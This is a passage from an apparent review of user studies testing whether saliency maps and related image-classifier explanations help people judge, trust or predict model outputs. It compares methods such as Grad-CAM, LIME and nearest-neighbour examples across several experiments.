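| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Automatic scores on which the method came first, out of 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The ratings did not differ significantly between the methods, but performance did, by a small margin. People who saw Grad-CAM maps estimated the model's accuracy better than the other two groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Guided Backpropagation got the best automatic scores, so each way of evaluating the maps led to a different conclusion.

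Kares and colleagues also checked whether maps with better automatic scores were associated with better estimates of accuracy. With Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation, people's estimates were closer to the truth when more of the map fell inside a box around the object. But for several scores, better values were associated with worse estimates. One of these was a score meant to measure faithfulness, in the case of Guided Backpropagation. With only 12 classes, some of these associations may reflect peculiarities of the classes.

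The study had no group without maps, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped. It does show that participants were more confident in their ability to use the maps than their results justified. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with saliency maps. They then got well over a third of the predictions about single images wrong, when guessing would get half wrong.

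Ratings of maps can differ sharply without showing what someone needs to know to make a decision. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) studied how a model's training affects the look of its maps. They compared ordinary training, adversarial training, in which the model practises on images altered to fool it, and adversarial training that also smooths the model's internal activity. For 20 small images, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision saw plain gradient maps from all three models. They rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision and whether they trusted the model's classification based on it. They also compared the three maps side by side and chose the most comprehensible.

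| Training | Enough information (1 to 5) | Trust (1 to 5) | Chosen as most comprehensible | Model accuracy, clothing images | Model accuracy, small photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

The students clearly preferred the maps from the adversarially trained models, and most of all those with smoothing. Yet they gave the lowest trust ratings to the model that was most accurate on unaltered images. Someone who used these ratings to choose a model for such images would end up with one that was about ten points less accurate.

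There can be good reasons to prefer the other models. On small photographs altered to fool the model, the ordinary model was 4.8% accurate, while both alternatives were about 54% accurate. But the students saw neither set of figures. They commented on how the maps looked, saying that those from the ordinary model were "too noisy" and that the smoothed ones better matched the object, as one would expect from Yang and colleagues' account. The ratings also did not track faithfulness closely. On the clothing images, an automatic faithfulness score was nearly the same for the three models (0.22, 0.21 and 0.23).

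Such ratings can show which maps people find clear and which they would rather work with. This is useful because people may ignore a map they can't read, and having them choose between maps of the same image, shown side by side, is a fair way to find out. But the ratings can't show that the raters were right to trust the maps, because the raters couldn't check them against what the model did.

It is also uncertain how much ratings depend on the content of an explanation. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) tested this with written explanations. People judged how large a model's error was with no written explanation, the right one, or a placebo (an explanation of a different prediction). Their accuracy was 45.0%, 47.9% and 45.8% respectively, with no significant differences. Average confidence was 3.95 with the right explanation, which was significantly higher than the 3.81 without an explanation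 but not significantly different from the 3.90 with the placebo.

Bhusal and colleagues did not include a placebo in their study. A saliency map from another photograph would make a poor placebo because people would see that it missed the object. The output of an edge detector on the same photograph would be a harder test because it lines up with the object but contains no information about the model.

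## Accepting or rejecting a single prediction

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether saliency maps improve people's decisions to accept or reject a classifier's label for a photograph. They recruited 320 lay people online, 161 for a test with everyday photographs from ImageNet and 159 for a test with photographs of 120 dog breeds. Eleven machine learning researchers later took the ImageNet test. The classifier was ResNet-34, a convolutional network that labels about 73% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

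Everyone saw the photograph, the network's top label and its confidence score, a percentage computed from the class scores. Each person worked with one of five displays throughout:

- **Confidence only**, the no-map baseline.
- **Grad-CAM**, the coarse heatmap from a late layer of the network.
- **Extremal perturbation (EP)**, which searches for the small set of pixels that gives the predicted label the highest score. These maps tend to mark a narrow area.
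- **Salient object detection (SOD)**, a heatmap from a separate network that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture. It ignores the classifier, so it serves as a control map.
- **Three nearest neighbours (3-NN)**, the three training photographs with the predicted label that most resemble the new photograph, judged by the activity in a late layer of the network.

Before each question, everyone also read a short definition of the predicted label and saw three random training photographs with that label, so even the baseline group knew roughly what a lorikeet, for example, looks like. Participants answered five practice questions with feedback, then 30 test questions mixed with 10 attention checks. Nguyen and colleagues excluded those who did badly on the checks.

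Each test drew on 450 images. The network had labelled 150 of them correctly and 150 incorrectly. The other 150 were adversarial images, photographs with tiny changes computed to make the network mislabel them. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%.

| Accuracy on all images | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
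| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| SOD | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| 3-NN | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown 3-NN did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM or SOD. Results for the three kinds of heatmap (Grad-CAM, EP and SOD) did not differ significantly, although SOD contains no information about the classifier. On dogs, people shown EP or 3-NN did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score, and every group scored below the 67% they would have got by rejecting every prediction.

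### Right labels and wrong labels

The share of labels that people accepted is more informative than their accuracy. The next table covers the unaltered photographs, half of which were correctly labelled. The discrimination $d'$ (how well people told right labels from wrong ones) is a rough estimate from the group averages.

| | ImageNet: right accepted | ImageNet: wrong accepted | $d'$ | Dogs: right accepted | Dogs: wrong accepted | $d'$ |
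|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 1.34 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 1.47 | 77.9% | 60.5% | 0.50 |
| EP | 86.7% | 39.7% | 1.37 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 0.35 |
| SOD | 83.8% | 39.6% | 1.25 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 0.46 |
| 3-NN | 89.3% | 36.7% | 1.58 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 0.39 |

Grad-CAM made people slightly more likely to accept both right and wrong labels, and hardly changed how well they told them apart. EP had a worse effect for images of dogs, where it raised acceptance of right labels by 4 points and of wrong labels by 9. Müller reviewed 68 user studies and found the same tendency. Saliency maps lead people to infer that the model is right, and to agree with it even when it is wrong.

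SOD is the exception, since its users rejected the most labels. Nguyen and colleagues think users doubted the labels because the maps looked poor, marking a dog's whole body or even something irrelevant. Users therefore caught more of the network's mistakes but also rejected more of its correct labels.

### What three similar photographs add

When a network mislabelled a bee eater as a lorikeet, three photographs of lorikeets made the mistake easy to see, because lorikeets have a distinctive blue and orange pattern. A heatmap of the bee eater photograph highlighted the bird, as it would have for a correct label.

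Neighbours also helped people accept correct labels that looked doubtful. In one photograph, plants partly hid a pack of African hunting dogs, and clearer photographs of the animals confirmed the label. For a cluttered scene labelled "caldron", one neighbour showed a very similar scene with what appeared to be the same man.

The neighbouring training photographs mostly help a person work out what the new photograph shows, which is enough to judge the label. They don't explain how ResNet-34 produced the label, because it doesn't compare the new photograph with its training photographs when labelling it.

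The advantage disappeared for labels that the network gave with medium confidence. Nguyen and colleagues found that about 63% of the photographs in that group misjudged by people with 3-NN had debatable ground truth. In one, the ground truth was "spider web" and the network had answered "spider". The neighbours showed similar spiders, and people who accepted the label were marked wrong.

With dogs, the neighbours often looked almost identical to the dog being classified. If the network labels an Eskimo dog a malamute, it can usually find three malamutes that look just like that dog. Grad-CAM and EP often marked the dog's whole face, which also seemed convincing. To reject the label, people needed to know which detail separates the two breeds, and none of the displays showed it.

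Nguyen and colleagues also blame lay people's limited knowledge of breeds. But people who said they already knew the breed were hardly more accurate. In the confidence-only group, they were right 61.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% for breeds they did not know. Having heard of a breed may not be enough to tell it from a similar one, such as a malamute from an Eskimo dog.

### The right object under the wrong label

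A saliency map can mark the right object even when the predicted label is wrong, because the evidence for the correct and incorrect labels is in the same place. For example, a network should use an Eskimo dog's face to distinguish "Eskimo dog" from "malamute", so a map for either label may mark the face.

For Grad-CAM on a network like ResNet-34, the link between map and score is exact. The last step of such a network averages each late grid $A^k$ over its $Z$ cells, multiplies the averages by learned weights $v_k^c$, and adds a constant $b_c$:

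$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k v_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

The gradient of $S_c$ with respect to every cell of grid $k$ is $v_k^c/Z$, so this is also the weight $w_k^c$ that Grad-CAM gives the grid. Adding up the map over all its cells, before ReLU removes the negative values, gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} = S_c - b_c$$

A saliency map spreads the class score over the image. If the network mistakenly gives "malamute" a high score for a dog of another breed, the map will therefore probably highlight the dog's face.

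Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out this identity and test whether the location of the highlights can still reveal errors. They trained two networks on chest X-rays from one hospital and tested them there and at two other sites. For each disease that a network reported, they measured how strongly the map was concentrated on the chest. They then scored how well this concentration ranked correct reports above false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

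| Convolutional network | Training hospital | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration of the Grad-CAM map on the chest | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Distance of the score from the decision threshold | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The network's confidence score was a better guide to errors than the map's concentration at every site. Adding concentration to an error detector based on confidence never improved it by more than about 0.01. No people looked at these maps, and a viewer might notice something that the concentration measure doesn't capture. Even so, a viewer who trusts a report because the map falls on the chest is relying on a cue that was useless at two of the three sites.

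### Localisation scores and people's accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues compared people's accuracy with three localisation scores for the same images, all based on a human-drawn box around the object. The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the map falls inside the box. Intersection over union divides the area that the map and the box share by the total area they cover. Weakly supervised localisation places a second box around the bright part of the map and counts a success if the intersection over union of the two boxes exceeds 0.5.

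For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations with people's accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15. Even the highest means that the score accounts for only about 5% of the variation in accuracy from image to image. For Grad-CAM on dogs, and for EP on both sets, all the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often judged a label correctly even when the map had missed most of the object, because they could see the object themselves.

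The correlations are low partly because only about two people judged each image with each method. This makes the accuracy for a single image a very rough measurement, which pulls any correlation towards zero. The comparison also covered only correctly labelled images, because the boxes belong to the true label. It therefore can't show whether better localisation helps people catch mistakes, although the dog faces suggest that it could make mistakes harder to catch.

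### People with the model, and the model alone

Labels can also be accepted automatically whenever the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, and otherwise rejected. With the best threshold, this method made the correct decision for 80.8% of ImageNet photographs and 81.1% of dog photographs. Nguyen and colleagues reweighted the accuracy of people using the model to match the mix of photographs in the original collections, then compared it with these figures.

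On ImageNet, people reached 84.8% accuracy with only the confidence score and up to 88.8% with heatmaps, the best result for saliency maps in the experiment. The gain comes largely from correct, high-confidence labels, which are by far the most common kind in practice. People accepted 98% of these with Grad-CAM and 92% without a map.

On dogs, people with only the confidence score and people with heatmaps all did worse than the model alone. One of these groups scored 76.5%, while accepting nearly every label would have scored 77.4%. People with 3-NN did best, scoring 82.9%, although they caught only a third of the mistakes in the test images. About 71% of the reweighted dog photographs had a correct and confident label, and people with 3-NN accepted 97% of those, compared with 87% in the baseline group.

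These comparisons somewhat overstate how well people did relative to the model. The test left out photographs on which the model's confidence was 30 to 40% or 60 to 80%, about a fifth of each collection, while the figures for the model alone include them. The remaining photographs fall into three groups. In the easy group, correct labels have high confidence and wrong ones low confidence, so a threshold near 50% gets every one right. In the hard group the reverse is true, and the threshold gets every one wrong. In the medium group the threshold gets slightly more than half right. Easy photographs make up about three-quarters of the mix and medium ones a little under a fifth, so the model alone would score roughly 85% on both collections. Against that score, people with heatmaps still beat the model on ImageNet by up to 4 points, people with only the confidence score tie with it, and nobody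 beats it on dogs.

### Were the images too easy, or the training too short?

Saliency maps improved accuracy on easy ImageNet photographs but not on hard ones, though one might expect them to be more useful on difficult images. ImageNet mostly shows familiar things, and a person who can see that a photograph shows a bus needs no map to reject "fireboat". On the easy photographs, accuracy was 85.4% without a map, 87.5% with Grad-CAM and 91.8% with EP. On the hard ones, it was 59.6%, 58.7% and 57.6%. Everyone found dogs difficult, and maps either made no difference to accuracy on them or lowered it.

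The confidence score may have left little for a map to add. But the score takes no extra effort to display, so a map that helps only when the score is hidden has limited practical value. The mix of photographs is a better reason for caution. Hard photographs made up a third of the unaltered test images but are under 8% of the reweighted ImageNet mix. The confidence score is misleading on these photographs, so a good explanation had an unusually large chance to help. 3-NN helped somewhat on ImageNet, with 65.0% accuracy on the hard photographs, but neither attribution method did.

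Five practice questions are few for learning to read an unfamiliar kind of picture. The 11 researchers already knew these methods well, but the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, no better than lay people. The six who used 3-NN were right 76.7% of the time. With groups this small, and no researchers in a confidence-only group, the result is weak evidence about Grad-CAM, but it makes it less likely that people only needed to know how the map works to do better. Long practice with feedback on the same model could still help, but this experiment did not test that.

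### Trust and scepticism

A good explanation should make people trust right predictions and doubt wrong ones. Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024), in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, measured these two effects separately. Their 139 participants saw a photograph, its true label and one explanation, but not the model's prediction. They then judged whether the model had been right. Each person answered 24 questions, four for each of six kinds of explanation, and the model was right in half of them.

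Five of the explanations were heatmaps: Grad-CAM, LIME, Integrated Gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and SHAP. LRP passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. SHAP estimates each region's average contribution across many combinations of the other regions. The sixth explanation showed only the model's numerical confidence in its top three answers.

| | Accuracy | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ |
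|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores | 69.8% | 75.2% | 35.6% | 1.05 |
| Grad-CAM | 60.3% | 78.4% | 57.9% | 0.59 |
| LRP | 58.3% | 74.8% | 58.3% | 0.46 |
| SHAP | 55.8% | 33.5% | 21.9% | 0.35 |
| LIME | 54.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.2% | 56.1% | 49.6% | 0.16 |

The plain numbers were significantly better than every heatmap. Labarta and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM was among the best explanations for trusting the model and SHAP was the best for questioning it. But the last column, again estimated from the averages, suggests that SHAP mainly made people doubt the model. People who saw its maps judged about 72% of all predictions, correct and incorrect, to be wrong. They caught most of the mistakes because they rejected most predictions, and they told right from wrong less well than people who saw Grad-CAM maps.

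No one judged the photographs with only the true label, so the study can't show whether any heatmap was better than no explanation. Hiding the prediction is also artificial, as Labarta and colleagues acknowledge. Someone who knows a photograph shows an Eskimo dog and sees that the model predicted "malamute" already knows the prediction is wrong.

A map's effect may even reverse depending on whether people see the prediction. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), people had to predict the model's answer. Maps multiplied the odds of a correct prediction by about 2.7 on unaltered photographs chosen because they tend to fool classifiers, but halved the odds on ordinary photographs that the model got right. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports the same pattern and suggests that maps remind people that the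 model may not classify an image as they would. When people can already see the label, they seem more inclined to read the map as support for it.

In a small study from surgery, people rated an AI tool as more trustworthy when its predictions came with explanations, but they were no more accurate. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality*, asked five people with engineering backgrounds whether software had aligned an X-ray accurately with a 3D scan. With the results reweighted to a realistic mix of cases, participants were right 55% of the time alone, 71% when they saw a network's prediction, and 68% when they also saw a Grad-CAM map and an indication of the network's certainty. The network alone was right 76% of the time, more often than participants in any of these conditions. Five people are too few to show that the explanations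 did harm.

### Comparisons and maps that people can edit

In later experiments, some of the same researchers asked people the same accept-or-reject question but showed them a different kind of explanation. Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, built classifiers that compare a new photograph with training photographs patch by patch. The explanation shows five similar photographs, with boxes linking the patches that matched. The boxes are somewhat like a saliency map, but they also mark the matching place in a second photograph.

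About 60 people used each display. On 200 species of bird, people with the better of the two new classifiers were right 69.7% of the time with the boxes showing and 65.7% of the time when the experimenters hid the boxes but left the same photographs, a significant difference. On ImageNet the boxes made no difference (77.2% with them and 77.6% without), and the group with no explanation did best, at 81.6%. That group worked with a different classifier, which made different mistakes, so its score isn't directly comparable with the others. The bird comparison with and without boxes doesn't have this problem, and it shows that marking regions can help when people can see from the marks which details to compare.

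Similar photographs from a single class show only how well the predicted label fits, which was also their weakness with dogs. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) again showed five photographs, but took one from each of the classifier's five most probable classes. Someone judging the label "Caspian tern" could then see four other species the bird might be.

| Birds | Five photographs of the top class | One from each of the top five classes |
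|---|---|---|
| Users | 33 | 27 |
| Accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels accepted | 77.7% | 50.7% |

People also accepted correct labels less often, but they got better at telling correct labels from wrong ones, with $d'$, estimated from these rates, rising from 0.58 to 0.82. No one has run this comparison with saliency maps for the top five labels in the same experiment, so it is unknown whether those maps would help as much.

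Another approach is to let people change the map. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) gave 18 machine learning experts the patch-matching bird classifier. One version had a fixed explanation, while the other let users choose which squares of a 7 by 7 grid the classifier should use and see its new answer. The experts then accepted or rejected the classifier's original label.

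Across 1,400 decisions, people were correct 72.7% of the time with the fixed explanation and 73.6% with the editable one, which was not a significant difference. With either explanation, they rejected about 60% of wrong labels. The birds were mostly large and well centred, so there was often little to correct by moving the classifier's attention. Editing might be more useful in a scene with several objects.

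When editing changed a wrong label to the right one, people rejected the original label 65% of the time. When the classifier gave the same wrong label whichever patches they chose, they rejected it only 53% of the time, apparently because they took the repetition as confirmation.

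## Telling four maps of the same image apart

A person who judges one label at a time sees only the explanation for that label. *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations; Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) instead showed people explanations for four candidate labels side by side and asked which label was right. Its 19 studies each had 50 Mechanical Turk workers, 950 people in all, who saw photographs of either birds from 200 species or everyday things from ImageNet.

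Two of the four methods in HIVE, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce saliency maps. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network after training. BagNet is a classifier designed to be easy to explain. It scores each small region of an image separately for every class, adds up the scores, and predicts the class with the highest total, so its heatmap shows the scores that produced the prediction.

The other two methods compare parts of the photograph with prototypes, small patches of training images that the model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each bird species and predicts the species with the highest weighted sum of similarities. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree and chooses a branch at each step based on whether it finds that step's prototype in the photograph.

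### Four classes without names

In the main test, called the distinction task, participants who saw heatmaps worked through ten photographs, five of which the model had classified correctly. Each photograph came with four heatmaps in random order, one for each candidate class. The candidates were the model's four highest-scoring classes if it was right, or its top three and the true class if it was wrong, so the true class was always an option. Participants picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the model had predicted.

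All four maps used the same colour scale, so that a class with weak evidence would not look as bright as the predicted class.

Kim, Meister and colleagues also hid the class names, because someone who sees a bus in the photograph would otherwise choose "bus" without looking at the maps. With the names hidden, only the maps distinguish the four options, so a person who ignores them will be right 25% of the time. The researchers left out a no-map baseline because that group would have had to choose between four blank options.

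| | Birds, Grad-CAM | Birds, BagNet | ImageNet, Grad-CAM | ImageNet, BagNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the true class, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 51.2% | 38.4% |
| Picked the true class, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | 30.0% | 26.0% |
| Picked the model's class, model right | 69.2% | 50.4% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| Picked the model's class, model wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | 35.6% | 34.0% |

When the model was right, people found the true class more often than chance with every method. When it was wrong, judging by the reported averages and spreads, they did significantly better than chance only with BagNet on birds, by 7 points.

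The task was different for the prototype methods and used only correct predictions. With ProtoPNet, people saw explanations for four species and picked the right one 54.5% of the time. With ProtoTree, they made the last two decisions in the tree, which led to one of four species, and were right 33.8% of the time.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that HIVE hid the similarity scores these models use and separated the prototypes by class, which many of the models don't do. Kim, Meister and colleagues simplified the displays because people in their pilot studies found the full versions overwhelming. The prototype results therefore apply to simplified explanations, and the omissions could partly explain participants' low scores.

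### The brightest map shows the model's choice

The Grad-CAM results for birds suggest that people could see from the maps which class had the strongest evidence, but not whether that evidence was any good. When the model was wrong, they could identify the class it had predicted about half the time, but they found the true class no more often than they would have by guessing.

The maps contain little else that could help. They show where the evidence for a class is but not what it is, and the participants did not know which class each map was for. If the network ranks the wrong species first, people who go by the strongest map will usually choose that species.

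Someone who always identified the model's choice and picked it would score 100% when the model was right and 0% when it was wrong, or 50% overall. The four groups with heatmaps all scored lower, from 32% to 49% overall.

The test is also harder than ordinary use because half of the predictions in it are wrong. The bird network behind the Grad-CAM maps was right 81.0% of the time. With that mix, the participants' rates would give about 63% correct overall (0.81 × 71.2 + 0.19 × 26.4), compared with 81% from always taking the network's first choice.

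Chance is a fair baseline for this artificial task, but a much weaker one than the no-map baseline for a real decision. In practice, people see the names of the candidate classes and can use what they know. Many would pick "bus" for a photograph of a bus every time. A score of 71.2% shows that the maps contain usable information about the model's choice. But HIVE has no condition in which people choose between four named classes without maps, so the score doesn't show that maps would improve decisions when people can see the class names.

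Kim, Meister and colleagues also ran a version of the ImageNet studies in which participants saw the photograph's true label, but not which map belonged to it. When the model was right, accuracy fell slightly with the label, from 51.2% to 49.2% with Grad-CAM and from 38.4% to 34.8% with BagNet. The label should help in a cluttered scene, because it tells people which object matters. The researchers suggest that it may instead have drawn people towards maps that fitted the object well, and a good fit is a poor guide to the right class. With 50 people in each group, differences this small could also be due to chance.

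### Why the maps look alike

BagNet's results are surprising because it is designed to predict the class whose map has the highest total. People only had to find the map with the most red and the least blue. They did so half the time when the model was right and about a third of the time when it was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that BagNet's maps for the leading classes look alike to people.

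For Grad-CAM, the formula explains how this can happen. ResNet-50, the network used in HIVE, has the same last step as ResNet-34, so Grad-CAM again weights each late grid $A^k$ by $v_k^c/Z$. Before ReLU, the maps for classes $c$ and $c'$ therefore differ at cell $(i,j)$ by

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k \big(v_k^{c} - v_k^{c'}\big)A^k_{ij}$$

If two species of tern have similar weights, this difference is small everywhere, but it can also be small when the weights are quite different. Suppose one grid responds to a black crown and counts towards one species, while another responds to an orange bill and counts towards the other. Both grids are active around the head, so after the sum over $k$ both maps mark the head, even though the network represents the two features separately.

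The *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* reports that when the network misclassified a bird, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on the bird 83% of the time for the wrongly predicted species, compared with 73% for the true species. A viewer who chose the map that best fitted the bird would therefore tend to choose wrongly.

The same measurements may explain why people did better with birds than with ImageNet when the model was right. For correctly classified birds, the map for the predicted species overlapped the bird more than the map for the runner-up did (0.38 against 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match). On ImageNet, both overlaps were 0.60, so overlap could not help viewers choose between the two maps.

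Even maps for unrelated classes can look the same. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) shows two nearly identical maps for a photograph of a dog, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". Telling maps apart is easier when the classes correspond to different objects in different places. Selvaraju and colleagues showed viewers maps for photographs containing two kinds of object and asked which kind each map was explaining. Viewers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation.

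Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, measured the similarity without human viewers. They computed maps for a network's first and second choices on photographs it had classified correctly, then tested whether the typical overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map was below half. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM failed this test with three of four networks, including ResNet-50. With the fourth, DenseNet, it passed when the maps came from the last convolutional layer but failed when they came from a normalisation layer slightly closer to the output. The choice of layer, which viewers never see, may therefore affect whether they can tell two classes apart.

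To fix this, they remove what the classes share by taking the gradient for the target class and subtracting the part that points in the same direction as the average gradient of the three classes the network most often confuses with it. The resulting maps passed the overlap test with all four networks. *Finer-CAM* (2025) has the same aim and marks details that separate the target class from similar ones.

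Maps of random dots would also overlap very little, so Williamson and colleagues checked that hiding the marked pixels still lowered the network's confidence. On most networks, confidence fell about as much as it did with the older methods, but on VGG it fell less than with three of them. Williamson and colleagues did not test whether people choose better with these maps.

### One explanation at a time

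HIVE also includes an agreement task. People saw one prediction with its explanation and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. The class name was again hidden. Kim, Meister and colleagues used this task with all four methods, and half of the predictions were wrong. The last column estimates discrimination from the group averages, as in the earlier experiments.

| | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | $d'$ |
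|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People accepted most predictions, including around 60% of the wrong ones. Kim, Meister and colleagues call this confirmation bias and conclude that people tend to believe predictions that come with an explanation.

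These numbers clearly show low discrimination, but not why participants believed the predictions. A group without explanations could only have guessed, so its accuracy would have been about 50%, but it might still have accepted two-thirds of the predictions if its members expected computers to be right. The accept-or-reject experiment with ImageNet and dog photographs did have a no-map baseline, against which Grad-CAM raised acceptance of wrong labels by only one or two points.

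Another version of the task added three example photographs of the predicted class to the heatmaps. With Grad-CAM on birds, acceptance of correct predictions rose from 72.4% to 83.2%, and acceptance of wrong ones fell from 67.2% to 63.2%. Estimated discrimination rose from 0.15 to 0.62, and also increased in the other three combinations of heatmap and dataset. Unlike a heatmap, the examples give people some idea of what the class looks like.

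*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) repeated both tasks on birds with 33 people, who each saw four methods. With Grad-CAM, participants identified the true species 49.0% of the time when the model was right and 32.0% when it was wrong, the same pattern as in HIVE. But they were much more sceptical than HIVE's participants in the agreement task, and accepted only 43% of wrong predictions. Grad-CAM was the best of the four methods in that task. The paper's own method, which shows matching parts of the bird in a training photograph, came first in the distinction task. Each method had only 99 answers per task, so a larger study could easily change these rankings, including Grad-CAM's lead over the new method in finding the model's mistakes and its 3-point deficit in the distinction task.

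With the prototype methods, people may also fail to see the similarities that the model found. HIVE's participants rated how alike each prototype and its matching region looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's similarity scores was 0.06. Participants correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple decision tree for classifying fruit, so they generally understood decision trees.

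### How much accuracy an explanation is worth to people

At the end of each study, participants stated how accurate a model that gave no explanations would have to be before they would use it instead of the model they had just worked with.

| Risk | Example in the survey | Extra accuracy required |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Recognising birds for science or education | 6.2 points |
| Medium | Recognising products at an automatic checkout | 8.2 points |
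| High | Interpreting the scene for a self-driving car | 10.9 points |

Some participants wanted to be able to check the model's reasoning, especially when the stakes were high. Others wrote that they did not care how it worked and would switch for an improvement of 1 point. The standard deviations, between 7.7 and 9.7 points, are about as large as the averages.

The extra accuracy people required of a replacement does not depend only on how much they valued an explanation. In the high-risk case, people who had used BagNet on ImageNet (66.7% accurate) asked for about 16 more points, while those who had used ProtoTree (81.7% accurate) asked for about 7. The two models' accuracies are 15 points apart, but the accuracies people required of a replacement were only about 6 points apart, at roughly 82% and 89%. Many participants may have started with a minimum accuracy for a self-driving car and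 calculated the extra points from that.

The answers also show what people want rather than what helps them. They asked for this compensation just after a task in which the explanations had rarely helped them catch a mistake. After the task, they rated their understanding of the method 3.8 out of 5 on average, and this fell to 3.5 when they learned their scores. One participant wrote, "I thought I would do a bit better!"

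Other surveys suggest that people usually put accuracy first when they have to choose. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, ran seven studies with 2,475 people, who valued interpretability more when the stakes were high but still prioritized accuracy. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* reports on two British citizens' juries, each with 18 members who deliberated for five days. The jurors preferred accuracy in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explainability at least as much as accuracy. These results are compatible with HIVE's, since someone who would choose an unexplained model only if it were at least 11 points more accurate would still choose one that was 20 points more accurate.

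## Predicting the model's answer after studying many maps

HIVE's participants judged one photograph at a time, using the explanations beside it. Someone who works with one model for weeks sees hundreds of its predictions and could learn how it tends to answer. To test this, researchers let people study examples of a model's predictions, with or without saliency maps, and then ask them to predict its answer for a new image. They often call people's accuracy on this task simulatability. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the model's answer, even when the model is wrong. As Tomczyk and colleagues point out, a person can identify a bird correctly and still fail to predict that the model will get it wrong.

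### Twelve examples of cats and horses

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* tested 64 people with a technical background. The network could recognise 20 kinds of object and report several of them in one photograph. Participants predicted whether it would report a cat in seven new photographs and a horse in seven others. Before each prediction, they studied 12 training photographs that the network represented as similar to the new one. The network had correctly found the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported it in three where there was none.

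Half of the participants saw an LRP map next to each of the 12 examples. Half of each group also saw the network's ten highest class scores. Nobody saw a map of the new photograph, so participants had to apply what they had learned from the examples. They earned £8 plus 50p for each correct prediction.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for those without. The difference is barely significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer out of every 14. The class scores made no significant difference, and participants' confidence was similar in all four groups.

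Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time. The network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, correctly in six and wrongly in four, so this would have scored 71%. In 67% of cases, participants predicted that the network would get the photograph right, but it did so in only 43%.

Participants overall correctly predicted the network's answer for 79.4% of correct detections, 46.9% of false alarms and 36.7% of missed animals. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false alarms and 43.8% for misses, apparently counting only people with maps, which is consistent with the overall figures. If so, people without maps predicted about 45% of the false alarms and 30% of the misses, and the two groups did equally well on correct detections. Most of the benefit would then have come from the misses, which is odd because the maps of missed animals usually highlighted very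 little. The paper warns against drawing conclusions about separate kinds of outcome, partly because the study included no photographs in which the network correctly reported no animal.

The maps had a larger effect on which features people mentioned as important to the network. Features that a map can mark, such as ears and legs, made up 83.9% of those mentioned by people with maps and 54.6% of those mentioned by people without them. But to predict an answer, a participant would also need to know how much each feature matters and how the features combine.

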